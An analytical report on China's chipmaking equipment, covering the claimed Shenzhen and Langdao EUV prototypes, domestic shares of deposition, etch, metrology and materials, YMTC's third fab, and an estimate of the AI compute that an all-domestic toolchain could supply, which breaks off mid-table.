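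The claim about salvaged parts is plausible, though the evidence for it concerns DUV machines. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, and the auction listings that Reuters found, some as recent as October 2025, were for older ASML lithography equipment. But an old DUV scanner can still supply useful parts. In *ASML takes first EUV preproduction tool order* (Montgomery, 2006), an ASML executive said that the company's first EUV machines shared some components with its DUV platform, including a sensor. Chinese toolmakers have also obtained parts they were not supposed to get. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Yuliangsheng immersion scanner uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML.

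It is less clear what the team has built. Reuters calls it a prototype of an EUV machine. In *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025), Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, interpreted the same article as describing a light source, and called reliable EUV light a difficult first step. The difference is large because a light source is only one part of an EUV machine. The only detail that clearly favours a whole machine is one person's claim that the Changchun institute integrated the light into the prototype's optical system. Reuters gives no figure for power, resolution or overlay.

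Still, the sources do not seem to be trying to impress anyone. They said the machine was crude compared with ASML's, lagged mainly because of its optics, and had made no chips. A machine that produces EUV light probably does exist in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether it can print a pattern.

### How an EUV machine turns tin into a pattern

ASML's light source drops molten tin through a vacuum chamber and hits each droplet with a laser. The laser heats the tin to about 200,000 °C, turning it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light in all directions, much of it at the wavelength the machine needs. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers part of this light and sends it through a small opening, the intermediate focus, into the scanner. Engineers normally quote a source's power at the intermediate focus, since light lost before that point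 never reaches a wafer.

Inside the scanner, mirrors spread the light into a narrow strip and shine it on the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. The strip covers only part of the pattern at a time, so moving stages carry the mask and the wafer through the light. The mask stage has to move four times as fast as the wafer stage and stay in step with it to within a nanometre or so.

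Each mirror absorbs some of the light. The best ones reflect about 70 percent, and the light bounces roughly ten times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, counting the mask:

0.70¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 percent

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 percent

Slightly worse mirrors would therefore halve the light on the wafer, even if their shapes were perfect. Mirrors with the wrong shape also blur the pattern, which more laser power cannot correct. This is why the weak optics that Reuters' sources describe matter more than the size of the machine.

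The tin also damages the mirror that collects its light. In *厚度决定速度*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, 王动 (2026) explains that tin debris settles on the collector and reduces its reflectivity, so fabs have to replace the mirror regularly. More laser power means more debris and a shorter life for the mirror. In a capacity model from GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, the collector loses about 0.25% of its reflectivity each day. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if its light source has enough power, is reliable and does not cause too much contamination, but a short demonstration tests only the power.

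### From light to volume production

Progress towards EUV production can be split into five stages. A team first has to make the light. Then the complete machine has to print sharp patterns on wafers and line them up with earlier layers. The last three stages are making chips that work electrically, reaching a usable yield, and manufacturing in high volume.

| Stage | ASML and its customers | Public evidence from China |
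| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | First working prototype in 2001 | Two anonymous accounts of the Shenzhen machine, and light sources in laboratories and at a trade fair |
| Patterned wafers | Demonstration machines, 2006–2007 | None from a complete scanner |
| Working chips | AMD test chip, 2008 | None |
| Usable yield | Over the following decade | None |
| High-volume manufacturing | 2019 | None |

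ASML's demonstration machines were already at the second stage when they left the factory. According to ASML (2006), it shipped them to research centres in Albany, New York, and Leuven, Belgium, after they had met targets for overlay and for imaging across a full exposure field. *EUV Tool Produces Images* (2007) reports that the Albany centre produced its first images less than six months after delivery. *Performance of the full field EUV systems* (Meiling, Boon and colleagues, 2008) showed contact holes (the openings for vertical wires) with a half-pitch of 32 nm, meaning the holes were 32 nm wide and 32 nm apart.

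The first working chip made with EUV came from AMD and IBM in February 2008. *AMD, Partners Produce Test Chip Using EUV Lithography* (2008) says they used EUV for only one layer, the first layer of metal wiring, on a 45 nm test chip measuring 22 by 33 mm. Earlier projects had printed only a small portion of a design with EUV. A working chip can therefore involve little use of EUV, so if the Shenzhen team announces one, outsiders will need to know how many layers the team printed with EUV and over what area.

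These comparisons put the Shenzhen machine behind ASML's 2006 machines. It produces light, some of which may reach the optics, but no source reports that it has printed a wafer. AI Futures Project matched it with ASML's machines of 2006 or 2008, which looks generous. If it is instead matched with ASML's 2001 prototype, which came 19 years before TSMC's 5 nm production, China would reach comparable production in 2044. That date is probably too late, because the Shenzhen team can copy a finished design, which ASML could not do in 2001.

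Meeting Beijing's 2028 goal would put China roughly where AMD and ASML stood in 2008, 11 years before they reached commercial production. Their plans slipped too. ASML researchers Benschop, Banine and colleagues wrote in *Extreme UltraViolet Lithography* that pre-production machines would ship in 2009, but ASML did not complete the first one until 2010.

The main obstacles were also different. ASML's demonstration machines had good optics but first ran on a very weak xenon light source, and ASML said in 2006 that it would need about 180 W to process more than 100 wafers an hour. The Shenzhen team reportedly can generate EUV light but struggles to get good mirrors. A machine with a weak source can still print test patterns slowly, while poor mirrors can stop it from printing anything useful.

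### The Langdao light source

Some of this can be checked with numbers, because a Chinese light source has been shown in public. Langdao Silex, the Shanghai start-up that promises a commercial product in three to five years, displayed its prototype at an industrial fair in October 2026. The company dates from 2024 and has roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The performance figures come from the company's product page, and booth staff said that 90 percent of the parts are domestic.

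According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), Langdao's light source fires a 1,000 W laser at tin, converts more than 2 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, produces more than 15 W, and can run for 100 hours without stopping. But EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that the product page does not state where Langdao measured the 15 W, and that nobody has verified whether the listed model was the one on show.

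The 15 W figure more likely describes light at the plasma than at the intermediate focus. The other figures imply 20 W at the plasma (2 percent of 1,000 W), and even a collector that caught all of it would reflect only about 70 percent, or 14 W. Since the company gives minimum values, 15 W at the intermediate focus is not impossible. If the figure does describe light at the plasma, perhaps 5 W would reach a scanner, assuming that the collector delivers about a third of it.

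#### Wafers per hour at 15 W

If the full 15 W reaches the scanner, which is a generous assumption, multiplying ASML's throughput by 15/250 would underestimate the prototype's throughput, because exposure takes up only part of a wafer's time in the machine. The machine also swaps wafers, measures them and moves from one field to the next, and a weaker light does not slow these steps.

ASML's throughput figures for its NXE:3400C scanner make it possible to separate the two. The machine processes at least 170 wafers an hour when the resist needs a dose of 20 millijoules of light per square centimetre, and 135 when it needs 30. Both figures are for a 250 W source, according to Fred Chen, who writes about lithography on SemiWiki.

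1. At a dose of 20, each wafer takes 3,600 / 170 = 21.2 seconds.
2. At a dose of 30, each wafer takes 3,600 / 135 = 26.7 seconds.
3. The extra 10 millijoules cost 5.5 seconds, so a dose of 20 costs about 11 seconds. The other 10 seconds are handling.
4. At 15 W, exposure takes 250 / 15 ≈ 16.7 times as long, or 183 seconds. Handling still takes 10 seconds.
5. The total is 193 seconds, or about 19 wafers an hour.

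Simple scaling would have given 10. But real products need more light than this. GlobalFoundries compared ASML's standard test wafer, which has 96 exposures at a dose of 20, with a mix of product wafers that averaged 127 exposures at a dose of 40. The product wafers needed about 2.6 times as much exposure time.

| Wafer | At 250 W | At 15 W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dose 20, 96 exposures | 170 an hour | 19 an hour |
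| Dose 30, 96 exposures | 135 an hour | 13 an hour |
| Dose 40, 127 exposures | about 90 an hour | about 7 an hour |

The 15 W column is optimistic because it assumes ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors, which China does not have. Chen also explains that stage speed limits throughput at low doses and source power limits it at high doses. If the stage was already the limit at a dose of 20, step 3 understates the exposure time, and the true figure for the first row is between 10 and 19. With only 5 W at the intermediate focus, the last row falls to two or three wafers an hour.

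ASML has also moved beyond 250 W. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that the company has raised a pre-series machine from 600 to 1,000 W and expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030.

A state that ignored cost could still use a slow machine. At seven wafers an hour, running half the time, a scanner would make about 32,000 wafer exposures a year. If each wafer needed nine EUV layers, ASML's figure for 7 nm chips, that would be enough for about 3,500 wafers a year. This assumes that the machine is accurate enough, which can't be judged from Langdao's figures because accuracy depends on the mirrors and stages.

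#### What the source may be for

Langdao may not intend this model for chip production. Its product page calls the model a low-power source and gives its brightness as 100 W per square millimetre per steradian. Brightness, which measures how tightly a source concentrates its light, matters most for machines that inspect masks for defects, because they examine one tiny spot at a time and don't need to illuminate a wafer. *High-radiance LDP source for mask inspection and beam line applications* (Teramoto, Santos and colleagues, 2017) gives the brightness needed for fast mask inspection as up to 100 W per square millimetre per steradian, the same figure Langdao advertises.

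Langdao's prototype compares much better with other inspection sources than with ASML's. The Japanese firm Gigaphoton reported a brightness of 120 in *Development progress of Gigaphoton’s LPP EUV light source for inspection systems* (2024), with 1,500 hours of continuous operation and 99 percent availability. Langdao nearly matches the brightness but claims only 100 hours. The company is also developing a high-power model, the FlintMicro-LPP, which HardverFokusz.hu says has passed the proof-of-principle stage.

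The booth staff said the prototype could be used for chip exposure tests, according to 上观新闻's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. A low-power source is enough to expose resist samples, so the two uses are compatible. But the estimate of three to five years to mass production covers only the source, not a scanner, and it may refer to a product for inspecting masks. The history of Western sources is also a reason to be cautious about such estimates. In 2006 the European supplier XTREME technologies planned to ship a source in the 10 W range that December and to have a 100 W production design ready by 2008. ASML had a 250 W source supporting volume production in 2018, ten years after that target.

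The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because nobody has explained whether it counts parts or their cost. The remaining 10 percent could be minor parts such as bolts, or the component that determines whether the source works. 王动 lists some of the Chinese suppliers, including the Changchun institute's network for collector mirrors and two firms with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences for vacuum equipment. He writes that China ran the laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum and controls together for the first time in this prototype.

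If Reuters is right, the Shenzhen machine did the same thing in secret more than a year earlier, so that claim is wrong. 上观新闻 more carefully calls Langdao's source the most advanced that China has shown publicly.

### Why so many announcements lead nowhere

Earlier claims about Chinese EUV give good reason to be sceptical. In 2025, social media posts hailed a Chinese EUV light source that uses an electrical discharge to make its plasma as a "DeepSeek moment" for lithography, after the Chinese AI company whose cheap models had surprised the industry. Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, replied that the source was a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power and "little more than a lightbulb". Rumours that Huawei would start trial EUV production that year never had a primary source, but they may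 have been a garbled account of something real, since Reuters later described a Huawei-coordinated prototype finished at about that time.

Other claims are technically true but easy to misread. Hefei Lumiverse, a company in Anhui province, said that a client had used its EUV light source "to produce 14-nm chips", according to an article posted on SemiWiki. The firm specialises in inspection, and the person who posted the article noted that the client probably used the light to measure or inspect chips. Headlines can also exaggerate results. The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES reported the tin experiments at Lin's institute under the headline *China cracks EUV light source barrier, builds new experimental platform*. In Jo's article, the Hanyang University professor Ahn Jin-ho compares Langdao with Esol, a South Korean maker of EUV inspection equipment. He says Esol could truthfully announce that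 it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but this would mean little for commercial production.

The least credible reports are rumours with no supporting evidence. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a military forum, quotes a post about a Chinese EUV machine called Hyperion-1. According to the post, the machine has a 50 W source, processes 10 wafers an hour and already makes small batches of 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and a successor was supposed to start commercial production in 2026. These figures are physically possible, since a good scanner with a 50 W source could process more than 10 wafers an hour. But the post doesn't identify a factory, customer or chip that would let a reader check its claims.

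CSIS attributes the recurrence of such claims to how China funds technology. Beijing puts large sums into many projects at once without much regard for efficiency, which leaves money stuck in ventures that are politically safe but technically hopeless. Local governments, universities and firms compete for attention and funding, and good news helps them get both. The analysis was prompted by a machine that the Hangzhou city government announced in 2025, which draws circuits with an electron beam, supposedly with lines 8 nm wide. Such machines are useful for research and for making masks, but they write a pattern point by point, which is far too slow for mass production. Chinese media nevertheless presented the Hangzhou machine as a way around ASML and the export controls.

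CSIS also thinks China times some announcements for foreign audiences. It points to a Huawei phone with a Chinese-made processor that went on sale while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. Ahn similarly suspects that Beijing may want to use the EUV prototypes to persuade Washington that the export controls are futile. The evidence for these motives is circumstantial, but the funding incentive alone would be enough to cause regular exaggeration.

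These incentives explain the Langdao display much better than the Shenzhen machine. Nobody in China announced the Shenzhen project. The state classified it, gave its engineers false names and kept the teams isolated from each other, so neither a local official nor a start-up could raise money by boasting about it publicly. A deliberate leak is possible, but it would be an odd way to signal strength, because the sources said so much about the machine's faults. The team may exaggerate in its reports to Beijing, and the two people may have repeated those reports.

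The CSIS analysis from autumn 2025 describes EUV machines as "firmly out of reach" for China. According to Reuters, a prototype in Shenzhen had by then been generating light for months. CSIS could still be right that usable scanners are out of reach. But discounting public boasts, as CSIS does, cannot reveal a project that the state keeps secret, and a secret project would worry a treaty partner most.

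## Chinese deposition, etch, metrology and materials

Even a good Chinese scanner would do only one of the jobs in a fab. Lithography takes about a fifth of a fab's equipment spending, according to *2026年度半导体设备行业策略*, a study from the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities (周 and 李, 2026). Most of the rest goes on machines for deposition, etch, cleaning, ion implantation and measurement. Chinese firms make competitive etchers and cleaning machines and are quickly gaining ground in ordinary deposition machines. They are much weaker in measurement and still buy many crucial parts and materials abroad.

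### What the domestic shares count

Estimates of the share of chipmaking equipment that China bought from domestic suppliers in 2025 range from 22 to 35 percent. The highest figure, up ten percentage points in one year, comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association (van Gerven 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Yole Group, a French market research firm, puts the share at 23 percent and expects it to reach only 39 percent by 2030. 周 and 李 divide the revenue of the main Chinese toolmakers by China's total spending on equipment and get 22 percent.

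The estimates for single types of machine differ even more. The Yole column below comes from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*.

| Type of machine | Industry association, 2025 | Yole, 2025 | Brokerage, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposition | over 40% | over 30% | 25% |
| Etch | over 40% | over 30%, with cleaning | 55–65% |
| Cleaning | no figure | over 30%, with etch | 50–60% |
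| Ion implantation | no figure | about 12% | under 20% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | about 12% | under 10% |
| Resist coating and developing | no figure | about 12% | under 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | under 5% | under 1% |

Yole's figures appear to measure spending. The association's seem to count machines, though Tom's Hardware reports them as shares of fab purchases without giving a unit. If Chinese firms received 18 percent of lithography spending, they would be selling about 15 billion yuan ($2 billion) of scanners a year. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, took in 27 billion yuan from all its products in the first nine months of 2025, and no Chinese scanner maker is anywhere near half that size. Chinese firms sell many cheap lithography machines to packaging plants, which would raise their share in a count of machines. The association's 35 percent and Yole's 23 percent would then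 be compatible if Chinese machines sold for a little over half the average price of foreign ones.

The brokerage's figure for etch is harder to defend. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has analysed revenue data that toolmakers report to the consultancy TechInsights. Chinese firms had 11 percent of the world market for dry etchers (the kind that use gases) in 2024, and China bought 42 percent of all chipmaking equipment that year. If China also bought 42 percent of the etchers, and Chinese firms sold all of theirs at home, their share of the home market was

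11 / 42 ≈ 26 percent

which is less than half the brokerage's figure. The same sum gives 17 percent for deposition. In 2025 China's total spending hardly changed, while ten leading Chinese makers of wafer-processing machines raised their revenue by 34 percent, according to 周 and 李 (2026), in *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*. Growth at that rate would have brought the domestic share to about 35 percent in etch and 23 percent in deposition.

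None of the three sets includes a count of process steps, which would be the most useful measure to a treaty partner. A wafer has to pass through every step, so a fab with Chinese machines for all but one kind of step still depends on a foreign supplier.

### Deposition

Naura, Piotech and AMEC are China's leading makers of deposition tools. CSET found that Chinese firms raised their share of the world deposition market from 2 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2024, gaining about as much as Japanese firms lost. American firms, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, held steady at about 61 percent, and theirs are the main machines that Chinese ones would have to replace. Naura, which also makes etchers and furnaces, was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA. Its strongest deposition products are machines for physical vapour deposition, which knocks atoms off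 a block of metal and onto the wafer. Naura's share of the world market for these machines rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024, while American firms held 86 percent. In chemical vapour deposition, where gases react on the wafer to form a film, Chinese firms reached 7 percent. Piotech won most of its share in the last two years of that period.

In atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the world market in 2024 and had not increased their share in five years. ALD matters a great deal for 7 nm chips made without EUV, because when multipatterning forms fine lines from deposited walls, a coat that is 1 nm too thick makes every line 1 nm too wide. The main suppliers of ALD machines are ASM International of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron. These machines account for only about 11 percent of spending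 on deposition, so China's domestic share of deposition tools could look healthy even with almost no domestic ALD machines.

CSET cautions that market share lags behind technical ability, and newer reports are more favourable. In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, calls Naura's machines a cornerstone of multipatterning at China's advanced fabs. This would mean that SMIC uses Chinese deposition or etch machines on its 7 nm lines, but he doesn't identify the layers. The evidence for memory chips is more specific. Piotech's share of one type of chemical deposition machine on YMTC's lines rose from 15 to 30 percent, according to TrendForce, which appears to count installed machines. AMEC's machine for filling contact holes with tungsten has also passed a fab's mass-production tests, according to Jiemian's *China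 memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*.

### Etch

Etch is China's strongest field. AMEC, founded in 2004, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A chamber is the sealed space where a machine treats a wafer. One machine usually has several, so the number of machines is much lower. Naura reports another 3,000 etch chambers. The two firms have taken over work in Chinese fabs that used to go to Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

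AMEC advertises its etchers for 5 nm and beyond. Triolo mentions 2025 reports that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools at its 2 nm fabs. This implies that TSMC had been using some, which is some evidence that Chinese machines are good enough for leading fabs. But AMEC's claim doesn't show that its etchers could do every etch step on a 5 nm chip, because a fab can use an etcher for just one undemanding step.

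AMEC's experience also leans towards memory. Triolo reports that at the end of 2024 it had more than 4,000 capacitively coupled chambers and 1,025 inductively coupled ones. Fabs use capacitively coupled chambers mainly to cut insulating films, including the very deep holes in memory chips, and inductively coupled chambers mainly to shape silicon and metal, including the transistors. 周 and 李 estimate that fabs worldwide use the two types in about equal numbers. Naura may supply more of the inductively coupled type, but Triolo gives no such breakdown for it.

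US legislators still see cryogenic etching as a weakness for China. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, would ban sales to China of cryogenic etchers as well as immersion scanners. Cryogenic etchers chill the wafer so they can dig deeper holes, which makers of memory chips need as they stack more layers. AMEC aims to join the first tier of the world's toolmakers by 2035.

### Cleaning and ion implantation

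Fabs clean wafers after nearly every step, and cleaning machines are easier to build than most other chipmaking tools. The leading supplier in China is ACM Research, which does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary, followed by Naura and Kingsemi. They are displacing two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, which had 59 percent of the world market in 2023. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong has ordered ACM's machines for its 28 nm lines and runs them more than 90 percent of the time. The brokerage's figure of 50 to 60 percent for the domestic share is uncertain, because the summary of the same study puts the share for cleaning below 25 percent.

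Ion implanters are a small market, under 3 percent of China's equipment spending in 2024, but a fab can't make transistors without them. Naura and two smaller Chinese firms, 先导基电 and 中科信, make them. They would have to replace the American firms Applied Materials and Axcelis. Yole says implantation "remains challenging" and puts the domestic share at about 12 percent. Neither Yole nor the brokerage specifies a node for its figure, so Chinese implanters may be used only for older chips.

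### Metrology and inspection

Skyverse, Wuhan Jingce and Shanghai's 睿励 make most of the Chinese-made measuring and inspection machines. KLA dominates the field, and Applied Materials and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech are also important. McGuire told Congress that foreign firms had 100 percent of the whole market. Every estimate in the table gives Chinese firms some sales, so his figure is wrong, though it may be close to right for the most advanced machines, which Yole describes as still largely imported. The association puts the Chinese share at 25 percent, about ten points higher than in 2022.

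A fab can run for a while on the foreign machines it already has. American firms have been barred from servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs since 2022, yet SMIC still makes 7 nm chips. The metrology gap matters more when engineers are trying to improve a new scanner, because they need to measure its errors precisely enough to tell whether each change helped.

Suppose a Chinese scanner has an overlay error of 2.5 nm and its engineers make a change that cuts the error to 2.0 nm. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the measuring machine has an error of 0.3 nm, the engineers see the total fall from 2.52 to 2.02 nm. If the machine's error is 3 nm, they see it fall from 3.9 to 3.6 nm. A real gain of 20 percent then looks like 8 percent, and smaller gains could easily go unnoticed. Engineers can average out random errors by measuring more points,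 which takes time, but repeating the measurement doesn't remove a constant bias in the machine.

Triolo thinks the most valuable knowledge of the former ASML employees in the EUV project is how to divide a scanner's permitted error among its parts, collect the right data and recalibrate repeatedly until the machine is stable. All of this relies on measurement, as does polishing a lens or mirror, because polishers have to detect a bump before they can correct it.

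### Parts, materials and software

A machine that counts as Chinese in these statistics may contain many foreign parts. Etch and deposition machines need vacuum pumps, valves, radio-frequency generators and gas-flow controllers. Many of these parts come from specialists such as Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan for pumps, VAT of Switzerland for valves, and MKS of the United States and Horiba of Japan for gas control. Chinese toolmakers could still buy many of them from US allies in late 2025 because, according to McGuire, the allies restrict only parts specially designed for machines already under their export controls.

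Chinese suppliers are catching up on the simpler parts. 富创精密's *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), the Shenyang parts maker's June 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about its accounts, reports that revenue rose 17 percent in 2025, to 3.5 billion yuan, but that the company made its first annual loss since listing. The average price of its mechanical and electromechanical parts fell by 60 percent, and that of its gas-delivery systems by 23 percent. A shift towards cheaper products could explain some of the fall, but the drop also suggests that Chinese firms can now make these parts in quantity and compete mainly on price. Chinese toolmakers are also in a price war, which the Needham analyst Charles Shi blames for their shrinking margins, according to Tom's Hardware. None of this shows that China can make the best valves or sensors.

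The immersion scanner on trial at SMIC reportedly still uses Zeiss lenses. Photoresist may be an even more urgent problem. Chinese producers still have less than 1 percent of the market for DUV resists. A fab tunes its exposure and etch settings to one resist, so changing suppliers takes months of testing. Resist also spoils, usually within about a year, which limits how much a fab can stockpile. A fab could run its imported scanners for years after a cutoff but would run out of imported resist much sooner.

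China is replacing other imported materials faster, and export controls aren't the only reason. Jiemian quotes a Chinese supplier as saying that Japan's Shin-Etsu and America's Entegris can't keep up with demand. Some Chinese fabs expect to buy more than half of their wafer carriers from domestic suppliers in 2026, up from very few in 2025. But wafer carriers are sealed plastic boxes, which are much easier to make than immersion resist.

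Fabs also need masks, and the machines that write the most advanced ones come from IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan. Triolo found no Chinese supplier with a comparable machine proven in production, and the Chinese mask maker Qingyi says its 28 nm masks are still under development. This gap is less urgent because one mask can print thousands of wafers, so a country needs few mask writers and can use the ones it has imported.

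Chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and fabs use related programs to calculate mask patterns. Since January 2025 the default US policy has been to deny licences to sell China the software for the most advanced designs. Empyrean is the best-known Chinese alternative. SiCarrier, a toolmaker spun out of Huawei, also unveiled design software in October 2025, but Triolo says it was for laying out circuit boards and filled no important gap. He thinks Huawei's chip design arm probably has the full source code of one of the big foreign packages. If so, China could keep using and modifying that package without its maker's help, and this use would not appear in the maker's sales records.

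### YMTC's third fab

YMTC, which makes the NAND flash memory that stores data in phones and computers, is the best test of how far a chipmaker can rely on Chinese machines. The United States cut it off from American machines and servicing in 2022. In April 2026 Reuters reported that more than half of the equipment for its third fab, in Wuhan, came from Chinese firms, including critical machines for stacking layers of memory. The fab was due to start operating late in 2026 and to process 50,000 wafers a month in 2027, half its planned capacity. YMTC's two existing fabs can together process 200,000 a month, and it plans two more.

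YMTC's existing fabs were running close to full capacity, according to its parent company's share prospectus, which Baptista covered for Reuters in August. So YMTC has kept two large fabs busy for nearly four years without American engineers, which suggests that Chinese fabs can maintain or replace American etch, deposition and metrology machines. This is little evidence that they can do the same for scanners, which ASML could still service. The prospectus also reports a gross margin of 77 percent for the first quarter of 2026, but that isn't good evidence of high yield because memory prices had soared.

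The third fab is a harder test, because Reuters doesn't say whether its figure of "more than 50 percent" counts machines or money. If it counts machines, and Chinese ones cost a little over half as much as foreign ones, Chinese firms received only about 36 percent of the spending. Beijing also has a reason to want a figure just above half. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* calls the fab the first leading-edge memory plant to comply with the unwritten rule that new fabs buy half their equipment at home. Triolo goes much further and writes that YMTC already has a fully domestic line for advanced NAND. That line presumably leaves out lithography, since no Chinese immersion scanner had entered volume production when he wrote.

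NAND suits China's strengths better than AI processors do. NAND makers add storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which requires depositing hundreds of films and etching holes about 100 nm wide and 10,000 nm deep through them. Etch accounts for 25 percent of equipment spending for NAND, compared with 16 percent for logic chips, which include processors. A 7 nm processor depends much more on printing fine lines and aligning dozens of layers, so it needs better scanners, overlay metrology and atomic layer deposition. A mostly domestic NAND fab can succeed without showing that Chinese firms can supply any of these.

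Triolo expects what toolmakers learn in memory fabs to carry over to logic. Some of it should, since a cleaning machine or a pump that runs reliably for a year at YMTC will probably do so at SMIC, and toolmakers can use the revenue to pay for harder projects. The carryover is less clear for the critical steps, where the machine has to produce a different shape in a different material. Beijing seems to recognise the difference. Triolo reports that the government's 50 percent rule leaves considerable leeway for advanced production because qualified Chinese machines may not be available. Its more ambitious target of 70 percent by 2027 applies to mature nodes, according to TrendForce (2026).

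### Which gaps matter most

McGuire estimates that an all-Chinese fab could manage only 90 nm, which matches the best dry scanner that SMEE sells. Lithography probably sets that limit, because Chinese etchers and cleaning machines already work on much finer chips. If Chinese immersion scanners become good enough for 7 nm, other shortages will limit the fab instead. The ranking below is a judgment of how badly a complete loss of foreign supply would hold back a Chinese 7 nm line. Ranks 3 to 5 are close.

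| Rank | Gap | China's position | Main foreign suppliers | Effect of losing them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Immersion scanners and their optics | About five machines for testing planned for 2026 | ASML, Zeiss | No new 7 nm lines, and existing ones slowly wear out |
| 2 | Photoresist for DUV scanners | Under 1% of the market | JSR, Fujifilm | Existing lines stop once stocks run out or spoil |
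| 3 | Metrology and inspection | 12–25% of purchases, mostly simpler machines | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Yields and new Chinese machines improve more slowly |
| 4 | Resist coating and developing | About 12% of purchases | Tokyo Electron | New scanners have no matching coater |
| 5 | Atomic layer deposition | Under 1% of the world market in 2024 | ASM International, Tokyo Electron | Line widths in multipatterning become harder to control |
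| 6 | Ion implantation | About 12% of purchases | Applied Materials, Axcelis | New lines are short of machines |
| 7 | Pumps, valves and sensors | Growing supply of simpler parts | Edwards, VAT, MKS | Chinese machines become less reliable |
| 8 | Mask writers | None proven for advanced masks | IMS, NuFlare | Little at first, since imported machines keep working |
| 9 | Design software | Partial substitutes | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Little at first, since existing copies keep working |
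| 10 | Other deposition | Roughly a quarter of purchases by money | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Delays while fabs test Chinese replacements |
| 11 | Etch and cleaning | About a third of purchases by money | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Screen | Delays at the most demanding steps |

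## How much AI compute an all-domestic toolchain could supply

Immersion scanners are the largest gap in China's toolchain, so a rough estimate of its output can start with them. Suppose China closed every other gap and only its own scanners limited how many AI chips it could make. If the plans reported in July 2026 hold, Chinese firms will have built 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027. Two formulas turn that number into computing power:

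wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

H100-equivalents per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield × H100-equivalents per die

### Wafers per month

In a high case, each scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and works 60 percent of the 730 hours in a month, and each finished wafer needs 34 exposures:

25 × 150 × 438 / 34 ≈ 48,000 wafers a month

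In a low case, the scanners expose 50 wafers an hour and work 30 percent of the time:

25 × 50 × 219 / 34 ≈ 8,000 wafers a month

None of these inputs comes from a Chinese scanner, because nobody has published performance figures for one.

The high case assumes that Chinese lithography machines run at about half the speed of ASML's best immersion machines. The low case assumes half the speed that Raaijmakers gives as the commercial minimum. He suspects that Chinese machines process only a handful of wafers an hour today, far fewer than in either case, so a third case assumes five an hour, with no improvement.

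The record of a mature scanner suggests an upper limit on working time. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives a record of 4,600 wafers in a day for one of the company's immersion models. A machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour would expose 6,600, so if that is roughly the model's rated speed, its best day reached 70 percent of the theoretical maximum. Sixty percent is therefore generous for a new machine from an inexperienced maker.

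ASML's count of 34 exposures per wafer probably leaves out the coarser layers, and fuller counts exceed 80. Fabs usually print the coarser layers on cheaper dry scanners, so the number of immersion exposures should fall between 34 and 80. An all-domestic fab might be closer to 80 because China's dry scanners are also poor. At 80, the high case drops to about 20,500 wafers a month and the low case to 3,400.

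### From wafers to computing power

The most suitable chip for the estimate is the Ascend 950, which Huawei began mass-producing in early 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, rates it at about half an Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei, the chip contains two processor dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each. About 143 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer.

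Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the yield. Epoch AI offers an illustration in which 70 percent of SMIC's phone processors work, each measuring 137 square millimetres. If defects fall at random across the wafer, a larger die is more likely to catch one, and the yield for a 400-square-millimetre die is

0.70^(400/137) ≈ 35 percent

SMIC makes those phone chips on ASML scanners, so 35 percent is high for a fab that uses Chinese scanners. The low case uses 10 percent, the bottom of the range that Korean experts expect from the Chinese scanner at first.

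Epoch AI also assumes that one chip in five fails during packaging. Each chip contains two dies and provides 0.5 H100-equivalents, so each good die contributes about 0.2 H100-equivalents after packaging losses.

| Input | High case | Low case | Prototype case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanners | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wafers per hour | 150 | 50 | 5 |
| Share of time working | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 34 | 34 | 80 |
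| Wafers per month | 48,000 | 8,000 | 340 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | 143 |
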